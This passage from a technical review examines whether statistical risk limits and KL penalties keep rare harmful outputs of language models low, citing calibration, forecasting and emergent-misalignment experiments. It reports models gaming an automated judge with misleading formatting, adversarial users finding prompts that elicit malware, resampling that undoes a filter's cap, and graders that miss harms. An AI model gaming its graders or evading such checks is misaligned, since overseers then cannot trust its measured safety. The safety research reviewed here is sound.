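The other two experiments used policy control. In the active-learning task, a statistical model selected which records to learn from in three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use. An artificial rule made some records off limits. Policy control kept violations at the 20% target while the prediction error fell, and in some cases the final error was lower than without control.

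The biomolecular experiment is the only one that applied policy control to a language model. Pythia 14M, a very small model, proposed sequences of 32 tokens, and an artificial test function scored them and marked some as infeasible. Later rounds trained the model with DPO on the results. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals rose above 80%. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A tolerance of 60% is 6,000 times looser than one in 10,000, so the experiment supports the method's general mechanism but provides little evidence about rare harms.

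### Limits on the tail

Chen and colleagues control CVaR and other weighted averages of quantiles without a reference model. Their method filters finished replies. In the calibration stage, the model generates several replies to each prompt, and an automatic scorer and human raters score each one. For any cut-off on the automatic score, the developer keeps the replies below it and records the worst human rating among them.

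Raising the cut-off can only add replies, so it can never lower that worst rating. The risk therefore never falls as the cut-off rises, which removes the instability problem. The developer picks the highest cut-off for which an upper confidence bound on CVaR is within the tolerance at that cut-off and at every lower one. In use, the model draws replies until one scores below the cut-off.

The guarantee holds even if the automatic scorer is badly wrong, because the human ratings determine the cut-off. A poor scorer makes the model discard more candidates or refuse more often. The guarantee covers choosing among a fixed number of candidates and refusing if none qualifies. It does not cover drawing more candidates after that number is reached.

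The paper's introduction promises guarantees for finite samples, but the theorem for the main version holds only as the number of calibration prompts grows without limit. It also assumes a continuous spread of losses, which a loss that is zero for most replies doesn't have. Two more conservative versions work for finite samples. One of them treats every quantile as if it might lie higher by

√( log(2/δ) / (2n) )

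where n is the number of prompts and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. With 6,000 prompts and δ at 5%, the shift is 1.75 percentage points. The method then assigns the maximum loss to the worst 1.75% of prompts, so its bound on CVaR over the worst 0.1% is the maximum loss, however good the model is. Bringing the shift down to 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million prompts.

Chen and colleagues tested all three versions on toxic completions by Llama 2 7B, with 6,000 prompts for calibration and 4,000 for testing. Each kept CVaR within its target, and the main version discarded the fewest drafts. But the tail shares s ran from 10% to 50%, and the "human" ratings came from Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier. The experiment therefore shows that the method copes with disagreement between two scorers, but it didn't test the method on the worst one reply in 10,000 or on real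 people's ratings.

### Limits with a stated confidence

Another approach is to train a model and then decide whether to release it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025), which preceded the RAD method, splits the prompts into two sets. It uses one set to train a model for helpfulness, with the usual KL penalty and a deliberately pessimistic limit on average cost, and the other to compute an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns no model.

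The algorithm guarantees at most a δ probability of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the limit. In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and δ at 10%, it never returned such a model. Thirty trials without a failure are just enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%. However, every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials include no case of the test stopping a bad model.

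A separate experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model used five increasingly strict cost limits. Safe RLHF, which has no such test, exceeded the two strictest limits, while the new method stayed within all five. Chittepu and colleagues ran only one trial at each limit, which they note can't establish a failure rate.

The safety test uses Student's t-test, which assumes that the average of the measured costs is normally distributed. That assumption is reasonable for a smooth cost score but dangerous for a rare event. If 4,000 test replies contain no wrong dose, the measured costs have a mean and standard deviation of zero, so the t-test's upper bound on the rate of wrong doses is also zero. Yet a model that gives a wrong dose in one of every 5,000 replies on average would produce none in 4,000 replies 45% of the time.

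Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative for bounded costs. It doesn't assume normality, but it is very loose for rare events. At 95% confidence, 4,000 clean replies give an upper bound of 1.9%, and lowering that bound to one in 10,000 would take 150 million clean replies.

### How many clean trials a strict limit needs

For a yes-or-no event, a direct calculation gives a much tighter result than either bound. If a model fails with probability q on each reply, the chance that n independent replies contain no failures is (1 − q)ⁿ, or about exp(−qn). This equals 5% when qn is log 20, or about 3. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

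| Limit on the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Labelling time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 50,000 hours |

The last row is about 25 years of full-time work for one person. A good model can also fail the test by chance. If wrong doses occur once in 50,000 replies, one-fifth of the limit of one in 10,000, there is still a 45% chance that 30,000 trials include at least one. A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would then need 47,000 trials in total, with no other failures.

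Testing several models makes it more likely that one over the limit will pass by chance. Suppose a developer tries 20 fine-tuned models that all slightly exceed the limit, and runs a fresh test on each, with a 5% chance of wrongly passing it. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. The developer has to use a stricter test for each model or keep a final set of prompts that is used only once.

With a hard cap M on the likelihood ratio, such as the quantiliser's, one set of labels can bound the failure rate of every tuned model within the cap. The hospital tests the reference model once and sets M to the hospital's tolerance divided by the upper bound on the reference model's failure rate. With 150,000 labelled replies and no failures, that bound is one in 50,000, so a tolerance of one in 10,000 allows M = 5. This takes five times as many labels as testing one tuned model directly, but the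 labels can be reused for later models, and a reference model already in use may have produced the replies anyway.

### Forecasting failures from smaller samples

The 3/n rule treats all safe replies alike, although some may have come close to failure. To account for this, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that the model would give a harmful reply to each test prompt, even if it gave a safe one. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to estimate the probability for the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

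The extrapolation assumes that the negative log of the highest harm probability shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a harm probability of at least exp(−20), and one in 1,000 has at least exp(−10). The exponent has halved, so the forecast for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 is exp(−5), or 0.7%. Further halvings give 8% for the riskiest prompt in 100,000 and 29% for the riskiest in a million.

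They tested this on Anthropic's models from 2024, with questions about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most tests they measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst prompt in a set of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

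The forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A risk limit needs an upper bound that rarely fails, but their method gives a best guess, and they leave uncertainty estimates to later work.

Later tests found a more consistent error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. According to the paper's theory, this can happen when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test set, because the highest scores in the test set then come only from ordinary kinds of prompt.

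They propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. In each training step, they split a set of prompts into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment, use the small set to forecast the highest risks in the large one, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. A model could become more predictable by failing more often, and this happened in an early version, where the highest probability of leaking a secret password rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks any direct training signal that would raise a prompt's risk.

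In the password game, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none. Training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with a factor of less than 6 for training that only reduced risk. In a navigation task with rare traps, the factor was 14, about the same as for ordinary training on reward.

Schwarzer and Niekum also checked whether a trained 4-billion-parameter model leaked the password later in its replies, in text the risk score didn't cover. The original model leaked it in 388 of 8,064 samples and the trained model in none. This is a large improvement, but even if the samples were independent, the 3/n rule would only put the leak rate below about one in 2,700 for prompts of that kind. The training also requires a large, realistic set of prompts up front, so it saves work mainly for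 developers who have to make many forecasts from small samples.

### Changed prompts and adversarial users

All these guarantees and forecasts depend on the calibration prompts resembling the ones users will send. Suppose a model gives wrong doses only for children, in one out of every 1,000 replies about their prescriptions, and these prescriptions make up 1% of the calibration prompts. The overall rate of wrong doses is one in 100,000. If the hospital opens a children's ward and children's prescriptions rise to 10% of prompts, the overall rate rises to one in 10,000, although the model has not changed.

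Schwarzer and Niekum prove that no matter how small the KL divergence between two sets of prompts is, the risk scores of their worst prompts can differ by any amount once the deployment is large enough. Very rare prompts contribute little to an average, which is also why a KL limit on replies is weak. Chen and colleagues suggest reweighting the calibration data to match the new prompts, and Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for changes and recalibrating. Both approaches need some data from the new situation, and users have already received replies by the time that data is available.

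An adversarial user is harder to plan for because they search for prompts that work. If one prompt in a million makes the model write malware half the time, it adds only one in two million to the average rate, but the user can send that prompt every time. Repeated attempts can also succeed when no prompt is especially effective. If each reply has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing malware, a user who tries 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it at least once.

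Dividing by U can undo the protection from policy control's cap. Suppose that on some prompt, the reference policy complies with a harmful request once in a million tries and otherwise refuses, while the tuned model refuses once in a million tries and otherwise complies. With M at 2, clipping leaves probabilities of one in a million for refusing and two in a million for complying. After the division, the model complies two times out of three.

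A developer could avoid this by answering from the reference policy after the first rejection instead of drawing from the tuned model again. The likelihood ratio would then be at most M + 1 on every prompt, and the model in this example would comply about three times in a million. The developer would have to recalibrate M for the altered policy and would keep less of what the tuned model had learned.

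### Faulty labels

Calibration limits the recorded loss, which may differ from the true loss. If labellers miss half of all wrong doses, a certified rate of one in 10,000 may mean a true rate of one in 5,000. False alarms instead raise the measured rate. If a grader flags 1% of harmless replies, the measured rate will be near 1% for every policy, including the reference policy, so no setting can meet a tolerance of one in 10,000.

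Errors that depend on the policy are worse, because training can increase the kind of harm that the grader misses. Chittepu and colleagues use the same learned cost model for training and the safety test, so a mistake that the cost model doesn't detect, such as a misplaced decimal point, goes undetected in both.

People can check the grader by reading a random sample of the replies it passed, but the same arithmetic applies. If they read 3,000 of these replies and find no harm, up to one in every 1,000 passed replies may still be harmful. That is ten times the hospital's tolerance of one in 10,000, and checking to that level would again take 30,000 human judgements.

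## Whether the penalty applied in training enforces the bound assumed in theory

The upper bounds on rare events and average losses all assume that the tuned model's divergence stays within some limit D. A developer who trains with a KL penalty instead chooses a weight b, a formula for estimating the divergence from samples, and where in the code to put the estimate. The developer rarely knows what D results from these choices, and some common combinations penalise a different quantity from the one in the theorems.

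### What a fixed weight leaves open

The divergence from a given penalty coefficient b depends on how widely the rewards vary. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ under the reference model, the best policy for the penalised objective has a divergence of σ²/(2b²). With b at 0.1 and σ at 1, that is 50 nats, and doubling every reward raises it to 200 nats with b unchanged. A run may stop well before it reaches the optimum, but then the number of training steps affects the divergence at least as much as b does.

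The same penalty weight also produces different divergences on different prompts. With b at 1, the best policy diverges by 0.125 nats on a prompt where σ, the standard deviation of the reward scores, is 0.5, and by 4.5 nats on one where σ is 3. The model therefore moves furthest on the prompts where the reward model's scores vary most, whether or not those scores are reliable.

An adaptive weight changes only after the divergence has missed its target. The first controller can change b by at most 2% a step, so a tenfold increase takes at least 117 steps. A hard constraint, such as the network that Cohen and colleagues designed for their teacher experiment, excludes every policy whose divergence exceeds the budget, regardless of its reward.

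Researchers sometimes treat the penalty as a constraint. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, define the training problem with a cap on the divergence, then compare their method with an ordinary penalty. When they used the penalty to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue and on programming problems, the divergence levelled off early, which they interpret as the policy reaching the boundary of its allowed region. But a penalty does not set a boundary, and with a different reward scale the divergence would have levelled off at a different value.

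Without any constraint, the reward eventually collapsed and the divergence spiked. The paper's method uses the reference model to lightly correct each reply, then trains the policy on the corrected version if it scores higher. With this method, the reward and the divergence both kept rising, so stable training didn't require a small divergence.

### Three estimators on a small example

Training code usually estimates the divergence with one of three estimators:

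k1 = log(ratio)

k2 = log(ratio)² / 2

k3 = 1/ratio − 1 + log(ratio)

Here the ratio is the likelihood ratio of the sampled token. k1 is negative whenever the tuned model assigns that token a lower probability than the reference model does, while k2 and k3 are never negative. k3 usually varies less than k1 from sample to sample.

Developers put the KL estimate in either the reward or the loss. If it is in the reward, the code subtracts b times the estimate from the reply's score, then makes high-scoring replies more probable. If it is in the loss, the code differentiates the estimate directly and treats the sampled text as fixed, so the gradient omits the effect of changing the model on which text it samples.

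In the earlier example of plain and flowery answers, the reference model gives the flowery answer 10% of the time and the tuned model 50%, so the true divergence is 0.51 nats. The true gradient with respect to the tuned model's log odds of the flowery answer is 0.55 nats per unit.

| Estimator | Plain answer | Flowery answer | Average value | Gradient, in reward | Gradient, in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
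| k1 | −0.59 | 1.61 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| k3 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

k1 gives the true gradient in the reward and none at all in the loss. The reason for the zero is that probabilities must add up to one, so the changes in log-probability cancel when averaged over the model's own samples. k2 has the wrong value but the right gradient in the loss, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives for single tokens. A chart of k2 would thus overstate the divergence in this example even while the penalty worked correctly.

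k3 in the loss is the version that GRPO made popular. Its gradient of 0.40 belongs to the divergence with the reference model first, the reverse of the one in the theorems. For rare outputs the swap matters a great deal. Suppose training has raised a reply from one in a million to 1%. The true gradient is 0.091, while k3 in the loss gives 0.010, about a ninth as much.

*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) explains this weakness. When the code samples a token, k3 in the loss pulls its probability down with a strength of b × (1 − 1/ratio). The strength is 0.9b for a token that has become ten times more probable and 0.9999b for one that has become 10,000 times more probable, so the pull is nearly the same for both. The penalty mostly keeps the reference model's usual tokens from disappearing.

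Putting k3 in the loss also changes the optimal policy. Suppose a one-token reply has a reference probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1, every other reply earns 0, and b is 0.1. Under the usual formula, the optimal policy gives this reply 2.2% of the time, at a divergence of 0.19 nats. With k3 in the loss, it gives the reply 90% of the time, at a divergence of 12.1 nats. Training would still have to sample the reply before reinforcing it, but after that the penalty would do little to stop its probability from rising.

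### What the placement does to training

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested k1 and k3 in both places. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with b between 0.05 and 1. The reward was an automatic check of the final answer.

| Placement | Average gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | Correct | Stable |
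| k1 in loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 in reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every b |
| k3 in loss | Biased | Stable |

k1 in the loss should behave like training without a penalty, and some runs did. The others became unstable, probably because a term that averages zero still adds noise. A developer could set b to 1, see a KL term in the code, and have no regularisation on average.

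Of the two stable placements, k1 in the reward produced more accurate models. At b = 0.05, its relative advantage for Qwen averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. For Llama, it averaged 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Shah and colleagues also measured the KL divergence with the reference model as the first argument. It stayed lower with k3 in the loss, as the formula predicts, but they don't think this explains the difference in accuracy.

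These results support using the correct gradient but don't show that a penalty is worth having in this kind of training. Higher values of b lowered accuracy, and the model trained without a penalty did best in an extra experiment on predicting the output of code. The penalty was more useful when the model trained on replies from versions several updates old, which large systems do to save time. In that setting, both stable placements prevented instability that appeared without a penalty.

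The advice to put k1 in the reward fails for standard GRPO. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, tried it on three Qwen3 models, and all three collapsed. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of replies and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all the replies in a group are equally correct, their rewards differ only through their log ratios, and the division cancels the penalty coefficient b. A penalty with b at 0.001 is then as strong as one with b at 1. Shah and colleagues used training methods without that division, so the two results don't conflict.

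Yao and colleagues identify a second fault in a penalty that treats each token separately. Suppose both models are equally likely to open a reply with a certain phrase, but the tuned model diverges by 5 nats in the text that follows. Making that opening more common increases the whole-reply divergence, but a token-by-token loss does not penalise the opening for this. Tang and Munos found the same omission in open-source code. The remedy is to sum the log ratios from each token to the end of the reply, multiply by b, and subtract the result after GRPO has normalised the rewards.

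With this change, the largest model solved 45% of problems from a 2025 mathematics contest in at least one of 16 tries, compared with 22% with k3 in the loss and 27% with no penalty. On the same contest, the 4-billion-parameter model did better with k3 in the loss, solving 51% of problems compared with 42% with the change. The ordinary penalty gave higher accuracy than no penalty on all six benchmarks for the 4-billion-parameter model, but lower accuracy on all six for the 30-billion-parameter model.

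Reusing old replies distorts the estimates further. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which concerns models that don't write strictly left to right, the k1 estimate fell far below zero as the policy drifted, although a true divergence can't be negative. Only k2 trained stably there. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) instead multiplies k3 by the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Because this factor depends on the current model, differentiating the product also restores the missing part of each token's gradient.

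### What the samples and readings miss

Even an unbiased estimator is right only on average over many samples. Suppose the tuned model gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 tries and the reference model gives it once in a billion. About 90% of batches of 1,000 replies from the tuned model won't contain it. In those batches, the estimate doesn't reflect the dangerous reply, and the penalty can't directly reduce its probability.

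When the reply appears, its log ratio of 11.5 adds about 0.012 nats to the batch average. In the earlier example of 500 positions where the tuned model favours one of two words 60% of the time, the log ratio of a whole reply has a standard deviation of 4.4 nats. The average over 1,000 replies then varies by about 0.14 nats from batch to batch, which is twelve times the effect of the dangerous reply, so a developer watching the KL chart wouldn't notice that effect. The code can reduce this noise by summing over the whole vocabulary at each position. That would catch a rare token in a common context, but not a rare sequence of openings that nobody sampled.

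The measured divergence also depends on which tokens the developer chooses. In their work on forecasting failures, Schwarzer and Niekum used small Qwen3 models and measured the divergence on ordinary prompts at the first token the model generated, which normally opens a block of private reasoning, and at the first token of the reply when they turned the reasoning off.

| Model | First generated token (nats) | First token of the reply (nats) |
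|---|---|---|
| Trained to make failures forecastable | 0.0064 | 1.35 |
| Trained directly to reduce risk | 0.95 | 2.44 |
| Minimal-change training, password game | 0.00046 | 0.025 |
| Minimal-change training, toxic prompts | 0.00004 | 0.052 |

The original model opens a reasoning block with a probability of 0.999, so a tuned model that still does the same shows almost no divergence at that token. For the first model in the table, the divergence at the reply is 211 times higher than at that token. Changing the position also changes the ratio between the first two models from 149 to 1.8. Cutting long prompts at the end instead of the beginning lowered the 1.35 figure to 1.02.

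For a one-in-a-million event, a KL budget of 0.0064 nats caps its probability at about 0.1%, and a budget of 1.35 nats caps it at about 12%. Neither cap applies to the whole reply, because later tokens add to the divergence.

Applying the KL penalty at the wrong token can disable it. In their first runs on toxic prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum applied it at the first generated token, and the models' replies collapsed. In the later minimal-change runs, they applied it at the first token of the reply, and the models still answered normally.

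### Which recipes keep the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models have stopped using a penalty to a reference model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open model, calls this common practice and states that removing the penalty caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets the penalty coefficient b to zero because the model has to learn behaviours that the starting model rarely produces, such as ending its reasoning early. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics, was trained without the penalty because two graphics processors didn't have enough memory to hold both the policy and the reference model.

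A KL term in a paper's stated objective is weak evidence that training used the penalty. *DeepTool* (2026) includes a KL term in its objective, but its table of settings gives the term a weight of 0.0. The paper relies on clipping to prevent excessive deviation from the reference policy. But clipping compares the policy with a recent copy of itself, not with the reference policy, so small changes can compound. If each update could raise a token's probability by 20%, twenty updates could raise it 38-fold.

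Other recipes keep the penalty. *iGRPO* (2026), which trains a model to improve on its own drafts, uses the k3 estimator in the loss. DeepSeek's developers keep their corrected version but report that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics. Ackermann and colleagues note that Kimi's developers kept a penalty in 2025 for stability. Lambert reports that the 2026 recipe for Kimi K3 has none.

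Two experiments suggest that dropping or weakening the KL penalty can hurt performance. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term got worse during training when rewards were sparse. That term restrained movement from the policy that generated the current batch, so it did not limit total distance from the starting model. In *Where to Look* (2026), a model had to move through a scene to reach a target view. Its success rate fell from 24.8% before reinforcement learning to 9.4% with b at 0.01, and still fell to 15.0% with a heavier penalty, b at 0.05.

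Most of these developers train on answers that a program can check, and they judge the penalty by its effect on accuracy. Their experience doesn't show whether a penalty is needed when training on a fallible reward model. But if a model is trained with b set to zero, the developer can't use the penalty to justify any value of D, and someone would have to measure the divergence after training.

### Gradient regularisation and reference resets

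Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues help explain why developers disagree about the KL penalty. The experiments compared it with gradient regularisation, which penalises steep gradients, and with reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. In the table, the chat figures are win rates against reference answers, and the others are accuracy on school mathematics. All the models are Qwen2.5 models.

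| Task and source of reward | Parameters | No regularisation | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Chat, reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| Chat, reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | – | 56.2% |
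| Mathematics, automatic check | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | – | 75.7% |
| Mathematics, language model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | – | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, language model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | – | 67.8% |

The KL penalty lowered accuracy when a program checked the answers and raised it when a language model judged them. Without regularisation, the policy learned to add brackets and formatting tags that misled the judge, and the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. This fits published recipes, in which the developers who drop the penalty are those with checkable answers.

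Gradient regularisation gave the best result in every row. It was also more robust than the alternatives to a weak reward model, though resets did slightly better with the most accurate of three reward models. Resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on summaries from 62% to 78%, but made no real difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (82.0%, against 82.5% with a fixed reference).

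Neither resetting the reference nor gradient regularisation enforces a divergence budget. Ackermann and colleagues show that the ideal policy after i rounds of training with resets is the same as with a fixed reference and a KL weight of b/i. For normally distributed rewards, ten rounds would allow 100 times the divergence of one. They attribute the gains from resets to flatter regions of the reward, and lowering b alone didn't reproduce those gains. Gradient regularisation doesn't limit the distance from the starting model. These experiments didn't test whether it makes rare harms less common, but if it does, a KL bound can't be the reason.

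### Measurements that would settle it

A developer can measure a finished model's divergence without relying on the penalty. The tuned model writes new replies to prompts held back from training, and the developer sums the log ratios over every token of each reply, including any private reasoning. In the 500-token example, 100 replies to one prompt would give that prompt's divergence to within about 0.9 nats. Repeating this over many prompts would show whether the model has diverged greatly on a few of them despite an acceptable average.

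The most useful experiment would train several models from the same initial model, varying b and where the estimator is placed, and report these figures for each. It would show whether any common recipe keeps whole-reply divergence near a chosen D, and on what share of prompts.

Researchers could check the reported divergence without relying on the log ratios by counting how often a specific event occurs in replies from the reference and tuned models. If the event rises from 0.1% of replies to 5%, the divergence must be at least 0.15 nats, by the same inequality that gives the rare-event ceiling. A run that reported 0.05 nats would have measured the wrong tokens or missed the replies that account for much of the divergence. In 30,000 replies from each model, the event would appear about 30 times for the reference model and 1,500 times for the tuned one. Those counts are large enough that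 researchers could run the check on a harmless planted event before relying on the same recipe for a dangerous one.

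## Whether staying close to the reference model keeps harm low

Limiting divergence, even when it is measured correctly, is useful for safety only if models that stay close to the reference model do less harm than models that move far from it. This isn't guaranteed, because a model can give wrong doses 50 times more often than the reference model with a divergence of as little as 0.003 nats. But a developer who limits divergence is relying on the kinds of models training tends to produce, and experiments can test whether those models do less harm when they stay close.

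### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained models to answer programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. When asked everyday questions unrelated to code, the models sometimes suggested self-harm or expressed racist and sexist views.

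*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports emergent misalignment in models with only half a billion parameters. It also found that training a single rank-1 adapter, one of the smallest add-ons a developer can train, was enough to cause it. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced it with reinforcement learning on reasoning models. But a small change to the weights can still produce a large KL divergence from the reference model, so these results don't show that a KL penalty would fail to prevent the problem.

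Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) tested such a penalty in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. In each run, they fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 7 or 32 billion parameters on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful answers about one subject (code, law, medicine or security). The training loss was the usual imitation loss plus b times the KL divergence from the original model, computed on the training text. They then asked eight open-ended questions on other subjects, each in three formats, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

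The table gives the share of misaligned answers from the 7-billion-parameter model. Before fine-tuning, the share was 0.08%.

| Training data | No penalty | b = 0.01 | b = 0.03 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 23.5% | 18.4% | 3.0% | 0.04% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 15.4% | 10.3% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Security | 26.3% | 19.6% | 13.8% | 2.0% | 0.08% |

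With b at 0.1, the penalty removed about 90% of the misalignment, and with b at 0.3 it removed practically all of it. In the larger model, b = 0.1 reduced the misaligned share from 35–41% to 2.5–6% on the three kinds of advice, and from 4% to zero on code. This is good evidence that staying close to the reference model helps, especially because the penalty was applied only to the training text and yet reduced bad answers to unrelated questions. The kind of closeness also matters, since a penalty on the distance between the two models' internal activations had almost no effect at any weight Kaczér and colleagues tried.

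A 90% reduction still leaves a lot of harm for a user with a strict limit. At b = 0.1, the model trained on legal advice gave misaligned answers roughly 30 times as often as the original model. By the rare-event inequality, a policy could increase the rate that much with a divergence of less than 0.1 nats on these questions. The experiment relates harm to the penalty weight rather than to the divergence each model reached, so it doesn't identify a safe value of D.

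Kaczér and colleagues cite an explanation from *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) that becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller change to a model's weights than becoming misaligned on only one subject, and that the result is more stable. The more harmful model is therefore closer to the reference model when distance is measured in the weights. A KL penalty measures differences in behaviour, and it does suppress the broad misalignment. But according to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo's group found this protection fragile, because minimal further training without the penalty let the misalignment spread. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model can't assume that a low divergence at release will protect against misalignment afterwards.

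Some measurements of emergent misalignment may be unreliable. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover after training on just a few good examples, but differences in reply length explained most of that recovery. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment varies from question to question. The percentages in the table come from only eight distinct questions and one training run per setting, so they could change considerably if the experiment were repeated.

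### What closeness costs

The KL penalty also reduced the behavior that the model was directly trained on. At b = 0.1, the share of misaligned answers fell from 52% to 26% on new coding questions and from 17% to 7% on security questions. This is useful when the trained behavior is harmful, but a KL penalty makes harmless behavior harder to learn in the same way.

To measure this drawback, Kaczér and colleagues built OpSwap, a set of algebra problems in which the symbols change meaning. In one version, the plus and multiplication signs swap meanings. They also experimented with questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, and with school mathematics. The mathematics runs used GRPO and a 3-billion-parameter model.

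| Task | Before training | Trained without penalty | Trained with b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, usual symbols | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| Plus and times swapped | 0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Minus and divide swapped as well | 1.0% | 34.3% | 1.0% |
| All four symbols reassigned in a cycle | 0% | 37.7% | 0% |
| Questions in Faroese | 0% | 41.6% | 44.6% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 90.7% | 87.7% |

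With the penalty, the model learned nothing about the changed symbols. The original model almost never answers these problems correctly. If it does so once in 10,000 tries, raising that rate to 30% takes at least 2.2 nats of divergence, more than 700 times the amount needed to make wrong doses 50 times more common. A limit on divergence tight enough to prevent that increase in wrong doses would therefore also prevent the improvement on these problems.

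The Faroese result is more encouraging, since the penalty slightly raised accuracy on a task where the original model scored zero. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how much the penalty hinders real tasks. In school mathematics, accuracy fell to 78% with b at 0.3 and to 61% with b at 1, which is worse than with no training.

Mixing in examples of good behaviour gave a better compromise on the smaller model. Kaczér and colleagues took ordinary question-and-answer pairs and picked those to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. They left out refusals, which had made the tuned models less coherent. Adding 5% of such data cut emergent misalignment by 94% on average, and the model learned OpSwap as well as it did without a defence. This method does not limit how far the model moves from the original. But between 11% and 15% of answers to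 the general questions were incoherent, compared with under 3% with the KL penalty, and on the larger model the penalty prevented more misalignment for two of the three kinds of advice.

The light corrections that Ma and colleagues use in place of a KL penalty don't limit distance from the reference model either. When they applied these corrections to a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model, average accuracy on four benchmarks outside the training data rose from 25.2% to 33.0%, compared with 29.3% for DAPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. They measured rewards and whether the code worked, so they could have missed a rise in rare dangerous replies.

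### Changes concentrated in a few tokens

A low average divergence can hide a large change in behaviour because a few tokens can determine the rest of a reply. *Sparse but Critical* swapped tokens between a tuned and an untuned model, in both directions. One model wrote solutions to competition problems, and the other chose the token wherever their predictions differed by more than a threshold.

For a model trained with SimpleRL, the more conservative of two methods, substituting about 38 of its tokens per solution raised the untuned model's accuracy on a 2024 contest from 8% to over 25%, the tuned model's level. In the other direction, substituting 29 tokens from the untuned model brought the tuned model back down to 8%. With a stronger model trained with DAPO, transferring the gains took 280 tokens and removing them took 173. The substituted words mostly looked reasonable to a human reader.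 At positions with a large change, the tuned model's first choice was among the untuned model's top three more than 80% of the time.

That experiment measured mathematical accuracy, but the effects of safety training can be just as concentrated. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured how far safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma diverged from their base models on harmful answers to 330 requests, and found much more divergence in the first few tokens than later on. The safety-trained models opened about 96% of their replies with a stock refusal, and the rest of the reply followed from it. Starting the base Llama model's reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its share of harmful replies from 69% to 2%.

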